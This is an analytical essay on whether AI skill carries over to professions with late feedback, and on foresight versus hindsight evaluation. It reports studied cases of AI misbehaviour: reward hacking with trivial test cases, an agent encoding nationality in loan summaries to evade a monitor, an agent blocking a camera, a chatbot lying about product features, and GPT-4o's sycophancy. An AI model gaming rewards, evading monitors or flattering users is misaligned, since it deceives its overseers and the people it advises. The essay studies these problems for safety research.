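The most widely cited evidence that skill from quick tasks carries over to slow ones is that AI systems can do longer and longer tasks. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed experts on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. Unlike the horizon in reinforcement learning, this is human working time. The best models in early 2025 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. By early 2026, time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons* (METR is the organisation that runs the measurements).

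This growth would be good evidence that skill transfers from short effort to long if training on short tasks had caused it. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that longer time horizons could instead come from direct training on longer tasks. HCAST's creators have published a description of each task in the set, which supplies most of the longer ones. Many of those that take people between 1.5 and 3.5 hours are exercises in cybersecurity or machine learning, and a laboratory can easily buy or generate more practice of the same kind. In either case, these benchmarks test long effort but not delayed results, because the model's result is available as soon as it finishes.

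Models also perform worse on messier tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original study had a success rate above 30 percent on the messier half of the tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, but they still do much better on benchmarks than in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use agents internally. At a success rate of 80 percent, the benchmark time horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times Google's. For the best models as of September 2026, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, while the internal figures were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

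The 26.7-hour figure is a conversion from ECI, a combined index of many benchmarks, not a METR measurement, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update published the day before Naam's article, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Naam credits METR with trying to make its tasks more realistic.

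A time horizon of 12 minutes sounds hard to reconcile with agents that do hours of useful work. The OpenAI data come from a second *Research acceleration* report, which OpenAI published in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these rates of success without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
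| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by only about 11 percentage points. If success follows a smooth S-shaped curve through those two figures, agents succeed 50 percent of the time on tasks of a little over two hours and 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. So the time horizon is short mostly because agents are unreliable even on short tasks. They do only somewhat worse on long ones. Some failures may not be the agent's fault. Naam discusses the objection that researchers sometimes assign impossible tasks. If a quarter of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not reach 80 percent at any length.

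The improvement since March may also be partly due to better delegation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The success rate was 79 percent for watching training runs for problems, but 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

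For slow professions, the most relevant part of AI research is deciding what to work on, since it can take months to find out whether an idea was good. The evidence for transfer is weaker for this part. In its September report, OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that the coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also found that AI was automating some components of AI research while people remained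 involved, and that the whole process had not sped up significantly.

These internal figures measure how well agents handle long tasks under realistic conditions, but hardly measure how they handle late feedback. OpenAI counts a task as a success when the agent has done what the researcher asked, whether or not the research proves useful.

### A simulated year

Some benchmarks compress a long period into a simulation. Vending-Bench 2 has a model run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and scores it on its final balance. Kellogg (2025) reproduced results for four models from November 2025, which are too old to show much about what current models can do but allow a rough check on whether skill carries over. Three of the models scored 76.2, 76.3 and 77.2 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and finished the year with $5,478, $1,473 and $3,839 respectively.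 The fourth scored 59.6 percent and finished with $574. The model with the lowest coding score therefore also made the least money, but coding scores don't explain the large differences among the other three. Vending-Bench 2 tests sustained work, but very little of its feedback is late because the model can see its sales throughout.

General Reasoning's KellyBench is closer to a slow profession because luck matters so much. An agent starts with 100,000 units of currency, builds its own statistical models and bets on a season of Premier League football. ZenML reports that every leading AI model available at the time lost money. General Reasoning attributes the losses to the industry's focus on coding and other tasks with one or two clear solutions. If that is right, the losses are evidence against transfer. ZenML suggests that the task may instead be too hard, since even the best possible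 forecaster might not beat the betting market.

That would explain a failure to make money better than it explains a loss. The standard Kelly rule for sizing bets tells a bettor to stake a fraction

$$f = p - \frac{1-p}{b}$$

of their money, where *p* is the chance of winning and *b* is the profit on each unit staked. If *f* is zero or less, the bettor should stay out. Suppose a bet at even odds (*b* = 1) has a 50 percent chance of winning, but the agent believes it has 55 percent. It will stake 10 percent of its money when it should stake nothing. After 100 such bets, with 50 wins and 50 losses, its 100,000 will have shrunk to about 60,500. A small amount of overconfidence is enough to produce large losses, and training on forecasts can reduce overconfidence directly.

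KellyBench tests an agent on a long task with noisy feedback. The season's profit is known at the end, but the agent learns the result of each match along the way and can adjust. Someone developing a drug for ten years gets far fewer results that bear on the final outcome.

### Testing the bet on slow decisions

A direct test would compare professionals with a model that had practised only on quick tasks. Researchers would give both the same information about, say, several hundred young companies, record their choices and wait at least a year for the results. They would have to keep the model unchanged and keep it from looking up later news. Trials of AI-designed drugs are a poor substitute, because they test the molecules together with the judgement of the people who decided which ones to develop.

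The researchers should also test the model as it was before it practised on quick tasks. If the practised model beat the professionals, its advantage might come entirely from pre-training. Only an improvement over the earlier version would show that skill had carried over. One reason to expect a limited effect is that the model Turtel and colleagues used was a poor forecaster until they trained it on forecasts.

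Suppose professionals pick the better of two companies 60 percent of the time and the model does so 70 percent of the time. The test would need about 350 decisions from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the model were right only 65 percent of the time, the test would need nearly 1,500 from each. A large venture fund could collect that many by recording judgements on companies it turned down as well as those it backed. After a year, though, it would mostly know which companies had raised more money, and it would have to wait much longer to learn which had been good investments.

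## The case for judging decisions before their results are known

A venture fund that records 1,500 judgements must wait years to learn which were right. It could instead ask experienced investors to grade the reasoning behind each judgement on the day it is made, and have all the grades within a few weeks. Supporters of foresight judgement would often prefer those grades even if the results were already known. One reason is that results depend on luck as well as skill. The other is safety, because an AI system rewarded for distant results may find ways to achieve them that its overseers neither understand nor want.

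### Good decisions that turn out badly

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students a medical case in two versions. A 55-year-old man has a heart condition that keeps him from work he enjoys. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation itself. His physician decides to go ahead. The man survives in one version and dies in the other. The students rated the physician's thinking from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). The average was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

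Judging the decision by foresight means using only the odds. If survivors can expect 15 more years, the operation gives the man 13.8 years on average (92 percent of 15), compared with 10 years without it. His death on the operating table would not change that calculation. Baron and Hershey afterwards asked eight of the students whether outcomes should affect the ratings. Seven said they should not, but their own ratings had shown the bias.

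The same thing happened with gambles decided by a roulette wheel, where nobody could have known more than the odds. In one case, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated his decision higher if the gamble he had declined would have lost.

In another experiment, the bias favoured the worse decision-maker. Students imagined a partner who drew a card from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then switched to an ordinary deck for a second draw. Each red card won money for both of them. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests the unknown deck is bad, but not after a red card. Yet of the 29 students whose partner won both times, 13 became more willing to let the partner choose for them again and one became less willing.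 Of the 29 whose partner lost, three became more willing and 12 less.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only 44 people said the outcome should not count, and even they gave higher ratings after a success.

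This is a good reason to hide results from anyone who grades decisions. It may also be a reason to keep results out of training, depending on how many there are. Baron and Hershey accept that results are informative over a series of similar decisions, because they show how likely each outcome is. A model could learn the death rate from a thousand bypass operations it recommended, but if it recommended only one and the patient died, it might learn never to recommend the operation.

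### Getting what you measure

The safety researcher Paul Christiano made an influential version of the other argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. Anyone can improve at persuasion by trial and error, because it is easy to see which methods work. But nobody can quickly observe whether Bob's vote helped create the kind of society he wants, so helping him requires understanding why some advice is good. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these two abilities, since a computer can try far more strategies than a person. Police who used machine learning to reduce complaints might suppress complaints instead of preventing crime.

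Waiting for the final result doesn't necessarily solve this, because the final result is a measurement too. Suppose a fund rewards an agent based on the price its companies sell for eight years later. The agent could earn that reward by learning to pick companies that will do well, or by learning to make weak companies look healthy until they are sold.

In *The spectrum* (2022), written for the research organisation Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun recommend process supervision, which means training a system on whether each step is sensible instead of on the final result. They give an example from engineering, the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. Training an AI system this way requires dividing a long task into short ones that make sense on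 their own, so that people can demonstrate or grade each one.

With outcome-based training, a business adviser model would learn from the returns on hiring decisions and product launches. Under process supervision, it would learn to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor who has evaluated them thoroughly, with the help of AI tools, before their results are known. According to Ought, process supervision works even for tasks whose outcomes are unavailable, such as policy or forecasting decades ahead, and gives the system no outcome measure to game.

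There is some evidence that grading steps can also produce better results. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that feedback on each step of a solution worked significantly better than feedback on the final answer, even when the test was whether the final answer was right. But the validity of a step in a proof doesn't depend on what comes after it. The telescope is also a fairly easy case, because its designers could rely on physics that other people had tested thoroughly. Investors have no comparably good theory for predicting which companies will grow. Ought also concedes that training a whole system on a final metric will almost always do better on that metric, and that this approach has usually worked better in machine learning.

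### MONA

Even when each step is graded, a system can still plan for distant rewards if training adds up the grades. It can take a step now because that step will make a later grade easier to earn. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a method that removes this incentive.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to maximise its expected return, which counts the reward for the next action and all the later ones. MONA drops the later rewards and puts an overseer's opinion in their place, so that in situation $s_i$ the agent learns to choose the action $a_i$ that maximises

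$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to take steps that help only much later, but only if the overseer can recognize their value in advance. Training also doesn't have to wait for the later results, although Farquhar and colleagues were concerned with safety rather than delay.

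In a programming test of the MONA training method, a language model first wrote test cases for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for correct test cases, even if they didn't cover the problem, and another for code that passed them. Suppose thorough and trivial test cases both score 0.9, but the code scores 0.6 on the thorough ones, because it fails some, and 1.0 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training uses the totals, 1.5 and 1.9, and so favours trivial test cases. MONA uses only the first score to adjust how the model writes test cases. That score is the same for both, so the model gains nothing by making them easy.

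| Environment | Intended behaviour | After ordinary training | After MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write good test cases, then code that passes them | Trivial test cases, and code that did badly on hidden ones | Lower measured reward, but better code |
| Loan applications | Rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the new text | Hid the nationality in the wording and used it to decide | About the best score possible without nationality |
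| Boxes on a grid | Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes | Pushed in one box |

In the loan test, the researchers rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while a separate monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent never triggered the monitor, but learned to vary its tone instead. It described the same income, barely above expenses, in reassuring terms for a Welsh applicant and as a concern for an English one, then approved the Welsh applicant and rejected the English one. An overseer reading one of these summaries would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

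In these environments, the reward that agents lost under MONA was mostly reward the designers had not wanted them to earn. In other settings, Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to make agents less capable. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer asked to approve that move would have marked it down, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it. Silver and Sutton make the same objection to having humans judge actions before their results are known. For this reason Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose misbehaviour people could usually still detect and correct.

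None of the three tests involved a long delay. The two with language models had only two steps each, and the grid was a toy environment. But the programming test resembles drug development in that a drug company helps design the trials its own drug has to pass. An agent rewarded for approvals could learn to choose patients, comparison drugs and outcome measures that make the drug look better than it is. With MONA, its reward for a trial design would depend only on how good the overseer judged the design to be.

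The overseer's opinion of an action has to be independent of its results. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on results. They had a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and scored the outcome, and the agent soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. Even a prediction market might bring the problem back, since traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the agent's summary without knowing why it was good.

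### Grading with rubrics

In professional fields, people often judge AI systems' answers before the results are known by using a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain or avoid. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,100 questions in law and finance, which 182 professionals contributed at the request of the data company Scale AI. Many are requests for help with real decisions, such as whether to go to court or arbitration, or which market to enter first.

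The expert who wrote each question also wrote 10 to 30 criteria for judging an answer. Each criterion is a statement that is either true or false of the answer, with a weight from −10 for a severe error to 10 for something essential. For example, if the positive criteria for a question add up to 60 points, an answer that earns 36 of them and makes one mistake worth −6 scores 30 out of 60, or 0.5. On the hardest questions, the best models of November 2025 scored 0.39 in finance and 0.37 in law.

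A rubric makes grading consistent enough to automate. When other experts reviewed the criteria, they agreed with 93.9 percent of them. Experts agreed less on whether a given answer met a criterion. Two experts scored 0.59 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The better AI judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. A trainer could use an AI judge to grade thousands of answers a day, and Akyürek and colleagues note that researchers are already exploring rubrics as rewards.

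But the criteria apply only to the text of the answer. PRBench does not measure whether a client who followed the advice would have won the case or made money, and the 93.9 percent figure shows only that lawyers and financiers agree on what good advice looks like. A rubric score is another early measure, like LDL cholesterol, but it rests on professional opinion instead of data linking it to late results. A rubric can also miss a good idea that its author did not think of.

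An AI judge without a careful rubric can do much worse. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) compared several systems that recommend a series of interventions. The judge gave its highest ranking to the system whose decisions had the worst outcomes, because that system fluently recommended too much, and such judges tend to reward length and confidence. The study covers only one task and one family of judges, and the researchers defined the outcomes themselves, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not how common it is.

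### When early ratings reward bad advice

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that foresight ratings can themselves cause misbehaviour. Someone who rates advice before acting on it has to predict how things will go, and the adviser can influence that prediction. Training on such ratings therefore rewards an adviser for making people optimistic.

Liang and colleagues ran an experiment in which customers had to ask a shopping chatbot which of three products had a feature they needed, such as 8K resolution in a television. When the chatbot was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of the purchases fell. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

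The proposed remedy is simulated hindsight. After each conversation but before the rating, a language model simulates what the customer would buy and what they would then find out about it. Language models also stood in for the customers and raters during training. The chatbot trained this way told the customer that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one chatbot or the other. Each person rated the service after deciding and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. The true value of a shopper's choice is −1 if the product lacks the required feature, 0 if the shopper buys nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. The highest possible value is therefore 1.

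| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the facts (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers' immediate ratings were similar for the two chatbots, although following one chatbot's advice was on average worse than buying nothing. This is strong evidence against letting people grade advice before they know whether it was true, but much weaker evidence against having experts judge it in advance, because the customers could not see the product details. An expert with the specifications and a rubric would have caught the lie about 8K resolution immediately. In professions where results come late, experts can check some claims but not others. They can check whether a memo reports the animal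 studies accurately, but nobody in 1985 could look up whether atorvastatin prevented heart attacks.

The missing specification sheet is also a problem for simulated hindsight. The shopping simulation used the true product details, but anyone simulating a drug programme would have to guess whether the drug works. Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulation is still useful, because the adviser's words cannot influence its errors and so the adviser gains nothing by deceiving anyone. But if the simulation overestimated how much lowering LDL helps the heart, it would train even an honest adviser to recommend the wrong drugs.

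In their response to *RLHS*, Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA does not address flattery, which takes only a single step, and that its agents still have an incentive to make an overseer think well of an action. But they regard hindsight feedback as the more dangerous remedy for very capable systems because it can reward multi-step plans, as it did when the frozen copy finished the loan decisions. They would rather keep foresight ratings and give raters better tools for spotting flattery.

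### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into the flattery problem on a large scale with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

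OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well in the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users in the trial liked the model. The company had no test for flattery at that stage, although its staff had discussed the risk.

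In this episode, both the users' quick ratings and the experts' unease came before any later results were known. The ratings were misleading, but the unease was justified. The experts' success was limited, though, because they had not identified flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Condemning the launch because it went badly would be outcome bias. A fairer criticism is that OpenAI knew about the risk beforehand and had not arranged to measure it.

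### Combining the two

Foresight judgement tends to reward whatever persuades the judge and to punish good ideas that the judge doesn't understand. Hindsight judgement tends to reward luck, and over a long horizon it can also reward hidden manipulation. Which errors matter more depends partly on whether the judge or the decision-maker knows more. Baron and Hershey told their students everything the physician knew, so the outcome gave them no further evidence about the quality of the decision. They say that outcomes are fair evidence when the decision-maker knows much more than the judge, especially if the decision-maker may want to deceive. An AI system that is more capable than its overseers could fit that description. So Farquhar and colleagues most want foresight judgement for the systems whose reasoning people will find hardest to judge without seeing results.

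Ought suggests a compromise for its business adviser in which people choose by foresight, and a model that predicts long-term results decides only between options that look about equally good to them. Suppose a company's experts reject 45 of 50 compounds and cannot choose among the other five. A model trained on past approvals then picks one. It may pick badly, but it can't pick a compound the experts rejected as unsafe or pointless, and the company has used its late results to make a choice its experts couldn't.

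Another option is to let the agent learn from results a limited number of steps ahead and rely on approval for everything beyond that. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the grid with the boxes. When they made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task, but if it looked too far ahead, it started blocking the camera. Even with very inaccurate estimates, the agent did the task without blocking the camera when it looked ahead by an amount within a middle range. That range was easy to find on a small grid where the researchers could see every move, but it would be much harder to find in a company.

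Developers could also use late results to check the judges instead of training the agent on them directly. A drug company could have a panel grade every programme at the start, store the grades, and later see which judges and criteria had predicted approval. If the programmes came from people or older systems, the new agent's results would stay out of its rewards, which is roughly what MONA requires. The number of programmes needed depends on how well the panel predicts approval. If 20 percent of the drugs it favoured and 5 percent of those it doubted won approval, the company would need about 75 drugs in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 15 and 10 percent, it would need almost 700 in each. Either way, the company would have to develop many drugs that its panel had advised against.

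## Whether expert judgement is reliable where results come late

Grading decisions before their results arrive works only if the graders know something that the results would confirm. Agreement like that among PRBench's reviewers doesn't show that they do, because people who learned a trade from the same teachers may agree even if the teachers were wrong. Psychologists have studied for decades when experience improves people's judgement and when it only makes them more confident.

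### Regularity and feedback

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition failed, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition was often very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that a professional's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must have stable links between signs that people can observe and what happens later, and the person must have long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under certain conditions.

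Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. Infections produce early signs, and the tests soon show whether the nurse was right.

Professions where results come late always provide too little feedback, but they differ in how regular they are. Drug development has plenty of regularities, since a molecule that blocks an enzyme today will still block it next year, but each chemist sees few results. Share prices have hardly any regularities that the public can use, because traders would already have acted on them. An AI model with access to everyone's records might therefore learn what no individual could in a regular field, but more records won't help much in an irregular one.

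Kahneman and Klein also discuss a 1992 review by psychologist James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and people who select staff. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Finance professionals and intelligence analysts, for example, get ample feedback on short-term tasks, but feedback on their long-term judgements is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The confidence they earn on the short-term tasks can carry over to the long-term ones.

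If so, drug developers may be reliable on whether a trial is large enough and unreliable on whether the drug will work, so it makes little sense to ask whether they are good enough judges in general to write a rubric. A rubric could present both kinds of criteria as equally certain.

Experts also cannot be relied on to sort the criteria themselves. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he remained just as confident about each new candidate.

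### When feedback misleads

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) calls an environment kind if feedback is accurate, plentiful and clearly linked to the judgement it tests, and wicked if feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Its example of a wicked environment is a New York doctor of the early 20th century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were obvious. He felt each patient's tongue before predicting typhoid, and his predictions always came true because he was spreading the disease with his hands. Faster results would have made him more confident without revealing his mistake.

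The education writer Didau quotes a more ordinary case from Hogarth's work. A doctor in an emergency room sees how patients respond to immediate treatment, but often doesn't get adequate feedback on how they do later. The doctor could become very good at stabilising people without learning which treatments help them most in the long run.

In 1978 Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn described how selection can produce false confidence. Suppose a firm accepts 100 of 200 applicants, and 70 percent of all applicants would succeed if hired.

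| Quality of the selector's judgement | Successes among the 100 accepted | Successes the 100 rejected would have had |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 80 | 60 |
| Worthless | 70 | 70 |
| Worse than chance | 65 | 75 |

A person who selects applicants sees successes only among those she accepts. Most of these people do well whether or not her judgement is good, so she concludes that her selection works. She would have to know how the rejected applicants did to find out otherwise.

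Even following rejected applicants to other firms might not show whether a selector is skilled. Hogarth and colleagues point out that a firm may give the people it selects special treatment, such as excellent mentors. If mentoring raises their success rate from 70 to 80 percent, a selector with no skill will look as good as a skilled one, because only 70 percent of the rejected applicants would succeed elsewhere. The same problem arises when a venture fund gives its companies money and advice.

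People who select drug candidates or venture investments get less flattering feedback, because most of what they choose fails. But they still rarely learn what would have happened to the compounds and companies they turned down. They are also prone to what Hogarth and colleagues call the hot stove effect, in which someone abandons a method after an early bad result and so never finds out that the result was bad luck. A cook can quickly try a method again, but a second try might take a drug company ten years.

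None of these problems depends on delay, and an organisation can reduce them without getting results any sooner. It could choose by lottery among borderline candidates, treat those it accepts the same as the others, and compare the results.

### Experiments on delay

The beer distribution game is a well-known test of how people cope with delay. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and decide how much beer to order from the next player up the chain. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, an unfilled order costs a dollar, and new beer takes at least four weeks to arrive. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

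In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analysed 11 games with 44 players, from students to senior executives. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Factory orders reached an average peak of 32 cases a week, although customers never bought more than eight.

The players' main mistake was to give too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received. On average they allowed for only 34 percent of it. Suppose a retailer is eight cases short and tries to close the gap every week. If she counts everything she has on order, she orders eight extra cases once. If she counts only 34 percent of it, she orders 8 extra cases, then 5.3, 3.5 and 2.3 before the first eight arrive, or about 19 in total. A government may be making the same mistake if it starts a second school reform because it sees no improvement a year after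 the first.

Most players of the beer game blamed outside events for the swings in their stock, though their own orders had caused them. Sterman suspected that this would make it hard for them to learn. Gonzalez and Lebiere later found that people do learn in the game. But a session takes about 90 minutes, so someone can play many times, whereas a minister may get one or two chances to reform a school system.

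In *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009) simulated four kinds of learner that had to divide a resource between activities. All four reliably found the best division when they judged the delays correctly. When they misjudged the delays, they learned much more slowly, and often they kept changing the division or settled on a poor one. The more rational learners had the same trouble. The trio's earlier *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback* gives the example of a factory manager who can spend time on production now or on improving the process. If she expects improvements to show results in three months and they take a year, she may give up on them after six months.

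This agrees with Kang and Kumar's proof that slightly wrong assumptions about delays can cause a learner to fail. It also suggests that an unknown delay does more harm than a long one. Drug developers know roughly when to expect an approval, but nobody knows how long a civil-service reform should take to show results.

Experiments with people have had similar results. In Rahmandad and Gary's *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, people ran a simulated service firm, and longer delays made them worse at finding good strategies. More information may not be enough to fix this. In *What makes dynamic strategic problems difficult?*, Rahmandad, Denrell and Prelec (2021) found that people did poorly on tasks in which a decision affects both immediate rewards and long-term capabilities, even when they had complete information.

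People can learn before the final result if they recognise promising positions on the way, as Samuel's checkers program did. Denrell, Fang and Levinthal modelled this in 2004 in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*. Their learner must complete a series of steps, and only the last is rewarded. It learns the value of positions backwards from the goal, as in temporal-difference learning, so it benefits from partial knowledge long before it knows the best route. But this knowledge is fragile when several people each know part of the route, because losing one of them makes what the others know much less useful. According to *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems*, organisational researchers have done little formal modelling of such problems, so it is hard to say how far this result applies to real companies.

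### Copying experts can improve on them

When Sterman replaced the players in his game with a formula fitted to their decisions, costs fell by about 5 percent. The formula repeated their mistakes, but without their erratic changes from week to week.

In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests, then fitted a formula to each clinician's diagnoses. The formulas were almost always more accurate on new cases than the clinicians they imitated. Fitting the formulas required only the clinicians' opinions, not the correct diagnoses.

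An AI model trained on expert ratings might judge somewhat better than the experts, even without training on any late results, because it is more consistent. But consistency removes only the errors that vary from one occasion to the next. If every investor on a panel overrates confident founders, the model will overrate them too.

Formulas fitted to actual results have a stronger record than expert judgement. A review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, found that mechanical predictions were clearly more accurate than people's in 63, about as accurate in 65 and less accurate in eight. Kahneman and Klein say that such a formula needs a measurable result, many similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Professions where results come late often lack at least one of these, so it may be impossible to fit a formula that could replace a mediocre expert.

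### Forecasting politics

From the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people who studied politics and economics for a living to forecast events, some of them years ahead, then waited to see what happened. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts' long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. The experts did best on questions about the next year, and their accuracy fell towards chance on questions roughly five years ahead.

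Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They ask how the 20th century would have gone if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. That is a good reason to doubt detailed forecasts of a whole century. But experts may also have forecast no better than newspaper readers because they had never had enough feedback to learn which of their ideas were right.

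Later tournaments support this second explanation for short-term questions. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, began a contest in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events and received regular scores. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, picked out the top 2 percent of its forecasters after the first year. They stayed well ahead the next year, whereas they would have fallen back towards the average if they had only been lucky. Brief training in probability also made forecasts more accurate. Political judgement can therefore be a skill, and people can improve it if they get prompt scores. However, most questions had answers within a year, so the contest provided little evidence about forecasts for the next decade.

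In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published a test over a much longer period, using forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. This is evidence against dismissing all long-range judgement. A weapons programme takes years and leaves signs that a specialist can recognise, while borders often change after sudden upheavals. The delay was the same for both kinds of question, so it can't explain the difference alone.

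### What a profession knows that its members don't

Professionals can learn from trials, case records and more experienced colleagues as well as from their own cases.

On some questions, doctors can clearly rely on trials instead of their own experience. Suppose three in a hundred untreated patients have a heart attack over three years, and a drug reduces this to two. A doctor who follows 100 treated and 100 untreated patients has about a 40 percent chance of seeing at least as many heart attacks in the treated group. A trial with 5,000 patients in each group would expect 150 heart attacks without the drug and 100 with it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Any doctor can then read the result in an afternoon. A doctor's opinion of statins today is reliable because of trials such as ASCOT-LLA, even if that doctor has never noticed a difference between treated and untreated patients.

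Professions can also pass on skills that practitioners can't put into words. The nurses who recognised infections early could not at first explain how they did it. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs the nurses relied on, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses from another hospital and built a training programme for new nurses.

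But the nurses' skill had come from quick feedback. Where nobody gets good feedback, colleagues may pass on errors instead of skill. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn which young players would succeed, yet Kahneman and Klein note that the scouts often overlooked important variables and gave too much weight to a player's appearance. A drug company's pooled records are more useful for recurring questions, such as whether a certain side effect in animals also appears in people, than for deciding whether to invest in an entirely new kind of drug.

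Rubrics should be more reliable where experts are repeating what their profession has tested than where they are relying on their own sense of what will work. Someone training a model on expert ratings could ask the experts for the basis of each criterion and give more weight to criteria backed by trials or records.

### Fewer juniors, fewer judges

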